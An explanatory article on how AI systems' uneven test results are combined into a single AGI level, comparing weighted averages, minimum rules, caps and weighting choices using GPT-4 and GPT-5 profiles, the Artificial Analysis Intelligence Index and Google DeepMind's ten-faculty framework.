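# How uneven AI abilities are combined into a single level of general intelligence

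## From test results to one level: the steps and a worked profile

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than just one kind, such as chess or translation. There is no agreed test for it, so researchers have proposed graded schemes that combine a system's results on many tests into one score or level, with AGI at or near the top. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so two reasonable formulas can put the same system at quite different levels.

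In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*), but the best models still made mistakes on very easy questions. On 24 November Google DeepMind released a test of such questions, including how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups the questions into families of four close variants and credits a family only if a model gets every variant right on every repeat. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter count. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), so it made at least one mistake in about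 one family in thirteen.

Another contrast comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them topped Epoch's index of AI capability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) found subtler gaps in one of those two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and it worked out how to control the device without public instructions and wrote six games on the first try. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard poetry course from 1941, it produced a website that was accurate but, to Mollick, joyless, and then a children's game about ringing bells. Each fix took minutes, but the model had noticed none of the faults by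 itself.

Mollick concludes that the unevenness of AI is no longer about simple errors. The mugs seem to conflict slightly with this, but both can be right. Simple errors have become rare on any single try, and Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the remaining wrong answers to misreading an image. Mollick's tasks hardly tested image reading.

This unevenness is called jaggedness, a term that goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with office workers that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first posted in September 2023. They described a frontier with some tasks well inside AI's reach and others, seemingly about as hard, outside it. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example that models able to solve complex mathematical problems could get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026),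 in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the earlier paper probably inspired Karpathy. Mollick, a co-author of the paper, pointed it out to Karpathy within minutes, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines jaggedness more exactly. It starts from a system's capability profile, which lists its scores on a set of tasks or abilities separately. A system is jagged if its profile departs from the human pattern of peaks and dips. An uneven profile is not enough, because people's abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over a large group. A system that fell short of people by the same margin at every task would be weak but not jagged at all.

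The demand for a single level comes mostly from people who have to act on the answer. A forecaster who names a year for AGI needs a test that a system either passes or fails, and so does a government or company that ties an obligation to AGI. Without such a test, the criteria shift each time AI masters something that once seemed to need human intelligence, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Definition of AGI*. Morris and colleagues add a reason to think a common level might be meaningful. They treat generality as a measurable baseline across many abilities, and think a rise in that baseline can give early warning of new peaks even while some weaknesses persist. Neither group wants the level reported alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call their total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend publishing the profile with it.

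### Six choices between the tests and the level

Turning test results into a level takes six choices: which tasks to set, how to group them, which people to compare the system with, what common scale to use, which formula to apply and where to draw the cut-offs. The formula is the most visible choice, but the earlier ones can change the result just as much.

Morris and colleagues describe three sources of tasks. The first is research on the human mind, which offers a manageable ten to twenty headings, such as memory and reasoning. But a good score on a memory test may be a poor guide to usefulness at work, and a list of human abilities omits things that only machines do. The second is lists of practical skills, which are easier to interpret but unwieldy. An American catalogue of work has 232 activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is records of what people use AI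 for, which show what matters now but go out of date as AI changes the economy.

How questions are selected within a list also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for their exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the exam collects known weak spots, it is good evidence that they exist, but not of how often an ordinary user will hit one. Filling one of a scheme's headings with such questions would guarantee a low score there.

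The tester also has to decide what counts as the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026 with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test and carries its notes forward), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, again with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Before any averaging, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, which is more than most disputes about averaging could change it.

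The next step is to group tasks into domains, which are broad areas of ability that each contain narrower tests. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists based on which test scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, divided among its tests. In reasoning, induction (working out the rule behind a pattern) is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unannounced changes of rule are worth one each. A domain score is therefore already a weighted sum, and it may not show that a model failed one of the tests. GPT-5 earned six points out of ten for hearing, with full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling similar speech sounds apart.

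The reference group is the set of people a system is scored against, usually either all adults or adults skilled at the task. Many schemes express the comparison as a human percentile, the share of the group that the system outperforms. The choice of group can greatly change the result. Most adults cannot program, so a system that beats 90% of adults at programming might still be a beginner among programmers. Hendrycks and colleagues name the "well-educated adult" as their reference, but their tests are harder than that suggests. One way to earn a point in science is to get the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, a university-level exam for American high school students, and that grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take it. Probably few graduates would get a full score, which Hendrycks and colleagues say describes a "highly proficient" person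 with mastery across all the domains.

Results then need a common scale, since nobody can sensibly average seconds with exam marks. Hendrycks and colleagues often use bands. Their induction test consists of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern, in one version described in words and another drawn as pictures. For each version a system below the 50th percentile of people earns nothing, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns one point, and one at the 90th or above earns two. Morris and colleagues prefer a standard score, which measures distance from the human average in units of human spread:

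z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's result, μ is the average human result and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results vary. Their worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it about two standard deviations above the average (z = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against an average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which puts it about one standard deviation below the average (z = −1.02). But Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics competitors as experts and the puzzle-solvers simply as humans, so equal z-scores on the two tests would not show equal ability.

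The next step is to apply the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the profile into one number. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking the mean of the two z-scores gives 0.49, above the human average, while taking the lower one gives −1.02, well below it. Finally, cut-offs convert that number into a level. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single cut-off, 100%, and call everything that reaches it AGI.

### What a cap throws away

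Many schemes cap their scores, treating any result above a limit as equal to the limit. Some cap is hard to avoid because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a vastly superhuman result is an extreme outlier in a profile, and a task no human can do may produce an infinite score. They suggest capping z-scores at ±3, or at a level that only the best 1% or 0.1% of people reach, but concede that any such cap is somewhat arbitrary.

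A cap at the human average lowers the mean much more. For example, if Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores are capped this way, the 1.99 for mathematics becomes 0, the −1.02 for visual puzzles stays the same, and the mean drops from 0.49 to −0.51. The model's average goes from about half a standard deviation above the human average to about half a standard deviation below it, although its abilities haven't changed. Under this cap, no system can average above the human mean, and a single below-average score puts it below.

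Hendrycks and colleagues set their caps higher, but still within human range. Their hardest mathematics questions are competition problems for school pupils and undergraduate probability and calculus. GPT-5 scored all ten points for mathematics in 2025, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score the same ten. They chose this deliberately, because they want to know whether a system has the abilities that educated individuals commonly have, and they say explicitly that they are not measuring a superhuman sum of everyone's skills. The design is sensible for finding out what a system lacks, but the capped score is close to useless as a guide to what the system can do at its best, because a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how far the system's abilities extend beyond the cap.

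### The profiles of GPT-5 and GPT-4

Hendrycks and colleagues applied their scheme to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. They print each domain as points out of ten. Multiplied by ten, the points become per cent of the marks available in the domain:

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
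| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, proofreading | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning | new problems, planning, others' beliefs | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds, images | 20 | 40 |
| Memory storage | keeping new information for later | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | fluent recall without invented facts | 40 | 40 |
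| Vision | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | quick reading, reactions, simple sums | 30 | 30 |

Each score is the percentage of available points a model earned, not a human percentile. GPT-5's 40 for vision, for example, means that it earned four of ten points, not that it outperforms 40% of people. Equal scores can also reflect different abilities. GPT-5's 40 for memory retrieval combines four out of six points for producing ideas and words fluently with none out of four for avoiding invented facts, while its 40 for working memory includes full marks for text and none for sound. Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither had any appreciable ability to learn something in one session and retain it for the next.

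Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. They remain useful here for comparing formulas because their full profiles are public, down to the individual tests, and the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain shows no newer model scored in the same way. The two profiles are a poor guide to what AI can do today, and a current model's profile would certainly look different. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unannounced rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a test on which GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7%. Memory may have improved less. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, still singled it out at the end of 2025 as a weak spot with very little improvement.

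Even so, GPT-5's ten scores can support different conclusions, depending on how they are combined. The published AGI Score is their equally weighted mean, and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, in AI Frontiers, uses it to describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". The other three results below are illustrative calculations from the same scores. Using the lowest score would suggest that GPT-5 had not started to progress toward AGI.

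| Way of summing up GPT-5's profile | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 57 |
| Median (midpoint of the ranked scores) | 50 |
| Lowest score | 0 |
| Domains at 50 or above | 5 of 10 |

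## The average: strengths offset weaknesses

The simplest way to reduce a capability profile to one number is a weighted mean. Multiply each domain score by a weight, choosing weights that add up to 1, and add the results:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the system's score in domain i, from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the weight of that domain. The AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues propose gives each of its ten domains a weight of 0.1. GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 570, so its AGI Score is 57%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 27%.

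The 30-point gap between the two models came from seven domains: reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6), hearing (6), vision (4), reading and writing (4), working memory (2) and knowledge (1). The ten points from hearing and vision reflect GPT-5's ability to handle sound and images, which GPT-4 lacked entirely. Speed and the two kinds of long-term memory contributed nothing to the gap.

The ten domains have equal weight, but they are divided into 47 components worth between one and six points each. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and its sample question is to plan a two-week trip through three European cities, meeting a friend on fixed dates. Drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds is also worth one point, and transcribing speech is worth four. Drawing circles counts as much as planning because speed has the same weight as reasoning and is divided into ten tests.

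Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally "to prioritize breadth" and cover the major areas of cognition. They describe their weights as one of many possible sets, accept that schemes involving more judgment could be reasonable, and do not claim that the domains matter equally.

### Agreement at 100%, disagreement below it

No domain score can exceed 100, so the average can reach 100 only when every domain does. If one domain is at 99 and the rest are at 100, the total is 99.9, and no other domain can score higher to make up the difference. A total of 100 therefore requires the same scores under the average rule as under the minimum rule, where the level depends on the lowest domain score. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, so a system can't qualify by offsetting a weakness in one domain with strength in another.

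The agreement depends on capping each domain's score at 100. Without the cap, a system could score 200 for mathematics and 0 for memory and still average 100 across the two. With the cap, as long as every domain has some weight, only a system with a perfect score in every domain gets a perfect total, so disputes about weights affect only partial scores.

No system has a full score yet, and for partial scores the average and the lowest score can be very different. Suppose one system scores 50 in each of ten domains, while another scores 100 in five and 0 in the other five. Both average 50, so both are "halfway to AGI" in the sense people have used for GPT-5. But the first system's lowest score is 50, and the second's is 0. Neither the average nor the lowest score measures how much work is left, since the missing points could be easy or very hard to get.

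If the cut-off is below 100, the disagreement affects whether a system passes. With ten equally weighted domains, each point missing from the total could reflect ten points missing from a single domain. The table illustrates how bad a profile could be at a given total.

| Total | Lowest possible score in one domain | Most domains that could be at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 99 | 90 | 0 |
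| 95 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 57 | 0 | 4 |

A cut-off of 95% would admit a system that earned only half the marks in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage. GPT-5 scored 57%, and 33 of the 43 points it missed were outside memory storage. A successor could therefore have reached 90% without any progress on memory storage, which they call "perhaps the most significant bottleneck".

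Ten more points in any domain add one point to the total, whether the domain goes from 0 to 10 or from 90 to 100, so the formula gives no extra credit for improving a bottleneck. A developer who cared only about the total would pursue whichever points were easiest to gain. This is why *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* calls the ordinary mean "strongly compensatory". Overlap between the domains mitigates this. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics also needs reasoning, and that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together. Fixing a weakness that holds back several domains could therefore raise several scores at once.

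*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest components ultimately limit its power, and says that several parts of the current AI engine are highly defective. This comparison fits rather awkwardly with the paper's formula, because adding up the quality of the parts is a poor way to estimate the power of such an engine. The total is easier to defend as a measure of how much of a fixed list a system has completed, which is less interesting but at least clear.

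### Workarounds that hide a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Developers often put an entire codebase into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) because the model cannot store what it learned in earlier sessions. They also connect models to search tools, partly because models recall facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues think that filling the context window is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that search does not replace a memory of the system's own experience.

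This differs from the offsetting in an average, where a high mathematics score makes up for a zero in memory even if the mathematics doesn't help the system remember. In a workaround, the system uses one ability to do part of what another would normally do. The risk is that this raises the weak domain's own score, so even a reader who looks at the whole profile doesn't see the problem.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, suggests finding out by running the same tests with all the aids in place, then with the aids degraded, then with none. In his invented example, two systems both score 80% on retrieving information. Without the aids, one drops to 20% and the other only to 65%. Reynolds would score systems with the aids degraded or reduced to a minimum, so the first system would lose most of its credit. That seems right for measuring the model alone, but less obviously right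 for a buyer, who will always have the search tool switched on.

### Choosing the weights

Reynolds's main complaint is that the AGI Score treats intelligence as a checklist of equally important abilities. He writes that equal weighting "isn't neutral" because it amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, given time, while one that cannot retain anything can never build on its experience. Under equal weights, a zero for either speed or memory storage lowers the score by the same ten points.

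He would prefer to weight each domain by how much it supports the others. He borrows this idea from how philosophers of science think about biological species, whose members share traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. On this view, general intelligence is a cluster of abilities that support one another, and the most important abilities are those whose loss would impair the most others. The direct way to find them would be to damage one ability at a time and measure the effect on the rest, but this would be unethical to do to people and is hard for outsiders to do to a commercial model.

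Reynolds therefore starts from a provisional formula:

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

The first ingredient, gᵢ, comes from human testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and gᵢ measures how closely each domain follows that tendency. The second, sᵢ, is a judgment about which abilities depend on which others. Both are shares that add up to 1 across the domains. He would vary λ between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the human data more weight than the judgment, and publish the resulting range of scores beside the equal-weight score. His example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

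In an illustrative calculation, applying those example weights to the published profiles raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to 30. Reynolds objects that equal weights give too much credit to a system with no lasting memory, but his example cuts the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, which raises the most such a system can score from 90 to 93. He also writes that his weighting rewards storage more than hearing, but the percentages he lists give hearing more weight.

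Part of the explanation is that Reynolds splits one human factor in two. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the map of human abilities behind the AGI Score, treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Together they get 14% in his example, the same as reasoning. The larger problem is that Reynolds wants a lack of memory to be decisive, and no choice of positive weights can make it so. In a weighted mean, gains in one domain always offset losses in another at some rate, and changing the weights only changes that rate. He needs a separate requirement, and he proposes one in which a tester teaches the system new material and tests it again in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. In the stricter of the regulatory tiers he sketches, a system would have to pass on retention as well as on the total, whatever the weights are.

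The human data may also be a poor guide to AI. Reynolds concedes that the data show which abilities vary together in people, not which abilities cause others, and that AI may differ. GPT-4 scores 80 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, which would be surprising given the human pattern.

This might seem to favour going back to equal weights, on the grounds that they are the least arbitrary choice when nobody knows the right ones. The trouble is that the defence takes the list of domains for granted. If someone splits a domain in two, and both halves score the same as the whole did, the new total is

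S′ = (nS + a) / (n + 1)

where n is the old number of domains, S the old total and a the score of the domain that was split. Splitting a strong domain pulls the total up and splitting a weak one pulls it down. The figures below are again illustrations from the published scores. The merged domain takes the midpoint of the two scores it replaces.

| Domains and weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
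| Ten equal domains, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Mathematics split in two | 28 | 61 |
| Memory storage split in two | 25 | 52 |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 28 | 61 |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30 | 64 |

GPT-5's score ranges from 52 to 64 across these options, though its abilities stay the same, and none of the options is contrived. Merging the two kinds of memory, for example, follows the theory more closely than the published list does. Equal weights are a reasonable default once people have agreed on the domains, but most of the arbitrariness then lies in the choice of domains.

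GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The choice of weights can change which of two systems ranks higher only when each beats the other in at least one domain.

Equal weights also do not give the domains equal influence on a ranking. *When benchmark inferences do not compose (2026)* points out that components with different spreads make unequal statistical contributions to a total. If every model scores about 90 for knowledge while reasoning scores run from 0 to 100, reasoning will determine the order, whatever the nominal weights. The paper also questions adding the scores at all, because putting a legal test and a quantitative test on the same scale from zero to one does not show that a gain of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement on both. It argues that letting one score make up for the other may be acceptable in a descriptive index,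 but not in a decision about whether to allow a particular use. For example, a system's high arithmetic score does not help a lawyer who cannot trace a citation.

### A working average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

These problems appear in practice in the Intelligence Index, which people use to choose between models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October. It is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter. The index is not a test for AGI, and a score of 100 would not mean human level. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the weights, shown here with the best result on each test at launch.

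| Category | Test | Task | Weight | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15% | 1,812 (rating) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | jobs across business software | 5% | 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | questions on long documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real software projects | 15% | 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complex jobs on a command line | 10% | 67% |
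| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research tasks on a command line | 15% | 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recalling facts without inventing any | 15% | 48 (own scale) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | very hard expert questions | 10% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, although it led only three of the nine tests. Six different models led at least one. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode and lost to it by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both tests have a weight of 15%, so the two results cancel out in the average. Equal weighting makes four points of software maintenance worth four points of scientific computing, without anyone having to argue that they should be.

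AA-Briefcase results are ratings built from head-to-head comparisons rather than percentages. Raschka (2026), who lists scores by category in a gallery of language models, converts the ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the best model's 1,812 becomes about 66 out of 100. Dividing by 1,500 instead would make it 87, and every gap between models on that test would count for a third more in the average.

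Raschka's breakdown also shows that a total can hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a total of 26, but it scores about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general questions, 19 for coding and 13 for science. None of the index's nine tests covers hearing or the storage of new memories, which are two of the ten domains in the AGI Score, so both effectively have a weight of zero in the index.

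Artificial Analysis changes the tests often, because a test on which every leading model gets a nearly perfect score no longer separates them. These changes can move scores more than new models do. The Decoder reported that version 4, released in January 2026, brought the top score down from 73 to 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in June, but only 50 in September under version 4.3, after the company had introduced harder tests. Because of such changes, the leading score fell from 60 in June to 58 in October even though the best AI had not got worse.

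Rankings also change between versions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was first and GPT-6 Astra second. The two tied at 53 in version 4.3. In version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Claude Fable 5.1 was not in the top three. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it, or plans to) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. It's hard to say which gap is the true one. The newer tests are harder and more of them are private, which makes them more difficult to train for, but they also cover a different mix of work.

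Artificial Analysis seems aware of this, and launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale. The main index is good for comparing current models, but it would be a bad basis for a fixed AGI threshold, since the company could move a system across the threshold by replacing a test. The AGI Score is steadier because its list of tasks stays the same.

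Although the index averages scores across tests, some of the tests limit how far success on one part of a task can offset failure on another. A model gets no credit for a FrontierCode task if it fails any check marked as blocking, and it gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets every criterion. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless a model breaks a safety rule. In results Artificial Analysis published in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, which is the score the index uses, but it completed every part of the job without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks.

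## The minimum: the weakest ability sets the level

The minimum rule ignores every score in a capability profile except the lowest:

L = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A system with nine domain scores of 100 and one of 20 gets a level of 20, and improving the other nine can't raise it. People more often state the rule as a pass-or-fail test, which a system passes if every domain score reaches a standard t. The two forms agree because all the scores reach t exactly when the lowest one does. The pass-or-fail form also allows a different standard for each domain. Forecasting questions that require a system to pass several tests together work the same way.

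A definition of AGI that contains the word "all" is usually a minimum rule. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that its launch essay reserves the term for systems with all of the human brain's mental abilities. The essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and one of the institute's directors, said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. A few basic failures might not matter much under an average rule, but under this definition they are enough to rule out AGI.

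The minimum can be a poor measure of progress. GPT-5's AGI Score is more than double GPT-4's, but both models have a lowest domain score of 0, for memory storage. The scoring is part of the problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues often give no points for results below the human median. A model can therefore improve a good deal at its weakest ability and still score 0. Scoring by human percentile would show more of that improvement.

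### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a profile made of such percentiles. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. The profile covers only what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it as well.

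Testers would first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions so that it could not have seen the answers in training. A large sample of people would then attempt the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they point out that real-world tasks often need knowledge gained through formal education. Finally, testers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

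Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the sample's median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on any of them, but they would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample covers everything people can do.

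These systems are hypothetical. The framework produces profiles but assigns them no official level, and it has no formula for combining the ten percentiles. It still comes close to a minimum rule, because the first two descriptions depend on whether any faculty falls below the median. Burnell and colleagues also write that lagging behind people in even one faculty would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

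Nobody could have produced a full profile at the time, because half of the ten abilities lacked good tests. In a post on Google's blog, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Missing scores are a problem for any aggregation rule. Under a minimum, a single missing score prevents a system from passing even if the other nine are high, but the system can still fail, because one low score is enough.

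### The case for a floor

Two months earlier, Morris and colleagues had written more directly that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level of AGI. They picture each level as a floor with peaks rising above it. Burnell is an author of both papers, but the earlier one gives its authors' opinion, not official Google DeepMind policy, so it doesn't supply the level that the framework leaves out.

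They trace the idea to Levels of AGI, an earlier DeepMind scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also treats that scheme's levels as minimum standards across tasks, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe them as human percentiles that a system must reach on most tasks. Under their reading, a system can fail some tasks completely and still qualify for a level.

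A two-test example from Morris and colleagues shows how the minimum and the average can change differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human average in competition mathematics but below it on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. The mean of the two results rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so it was above the human average for both models, while the minimum rose from −1.02 to 0.47 and was above it only for Gemini 3 Pro. Two tests are far too few to show general ability, but the minimum does reflect the larger improvement, which was on the puzzles.

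The main argument for a floor is that important tasks usually need more than one ability. Morris and colleagues cite planning a biological attack and breaking into a computer system, which require reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. They also think a model probably needs some minimal skill at memory or planning to have much impact, even if it is very good at mathematics. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated social interactions. They admit that researchers have not yet demonstrated these links.

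Publishing a system's minimum level would also give ordinary users a simple warning. Morris and colleagues worry that people who see a system do something brilliant will overestimate how well it does everything else and trust it too much.

But they also give a good reason not to look only at the weakest ability. A system that excelled in a few areas could transform society long before its weakest ability reached human level, and anyone tracking only that ability would be taken by surprise. Something like this has already happened in mathematics, where AI has solved open problems while the best models still get very easy questions wrong. The weakest ability seems a better guide to whether a system can take over a whole job than to how much it can contribute to one. Morris and colleagues suspect that systems with very uneven abilities will tend to complement human workers, who can cover the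 gaps, and that more even systems may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough to replace people quite suddenly.

### Measurement error

The lowest of ten measurements is often just the one with the worst luck. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system is truly at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are independent. Any one score will then be above 50 about 84% of the time, but the chance that all ten will be is

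0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Under the minimum rule, a system that should pass at the median would fail more than four times in five. Its lowest measured score would be about 47 on average, although none of its abilities is really below 55. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to be at about the 63rd percentile on every ability. Under the average rule, the errors mostly cancel. The mean of the ten scores has an error of only about 1.6 points, so the same system would score above 50 about 99.9% of the time.

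An error of 5 points is not large. Near the median, it corresponds to about an eighth of a standard deviation in ability, or two points on the usual IQ scale. Burnell and colleagues list several sources of error that could easily add up to more: badly written or narrow sets of tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give wildly different results on the same task. Some errors would affect several faculties at once, which helps a little because the system then has fewer separate chances to be unlucky. If a clumsy set-up raised or lowered all ten scores together, the system's chance of passing would be higher than 18%, but never higher than the 84% for a single faculty.

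Testers could allow for measurement error by changing the passing score, but each change risks a different mistake. If they required scores high enough to rule out luck at the usual 5% level, here 58 on every faculty, a system truly at the 55th percentile on all of them would almost never pass. If they failed systems only for scores clearly below the median, here below 42, that system would pass 96% of the time. But a system truly at the 45th percentile on one faculty and far above the median on the rest would also pass about three times in four.

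More testing is a better remedy, though it would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Four times as many questions would roughly halve the random error, and the system at 55 would then pass 79% of the time.

### A longer list can only lower the level

Adding a domain to the list can never raise the lowest score, and it lowers that score if the new domain scores below all the others. Splitting a domain has a similar effect. If the old score was an average of two parts, at least one part must score at or below that average, so the minimum stays the same or falls.

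In one respect this makes the minimum steadier than the average. Splitting GPT-5's mathematics in two raises its average by 4 points but leaves its lowest score at 0. It makes no difference how many times a list counts a strength. What matters is whether a weakness has its own entry, as these illustrative calculations from GPT-5's published scores show:

| List of domains | Average | Lowest score |
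|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, as published | 57 | 0 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 61 | 20 |
| Memory storage left out | 63 | 30 |
| Memory storage and speed left out | 68 | 40 |

Leaving out memory storage raises GPT-5's average by 6 points and its minimum by 30. At least six of the ten domains contain a test on which GPT-5 scored zero. If every test counted as a domain, a successor that learned to store memories perfectly could still have a minimum of zero because it scored zero on the rhythm test.

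The lists of ten from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind differ in ways that could decide whether a system passes. The first has a separate domain for speed, and the second instead has a separate faculty for metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues also count understanding other people's beliefs as part of reasoning, so strength elsewhere in reasoning can hide a weakness there. Burnell and colleagues put it under social cognition, where a weakness would be harder to miss.

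Burnell and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point and expect to revise it. This is sensible for a research programme but awkward for a minimum rule, because each added ability could turn a pass into a fail. They currently leave out smell, touch and the sense of temperature because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligence. If smell were added as a separate ability, a minimum rule would put nearly every current AI system at the bottom of the scale.

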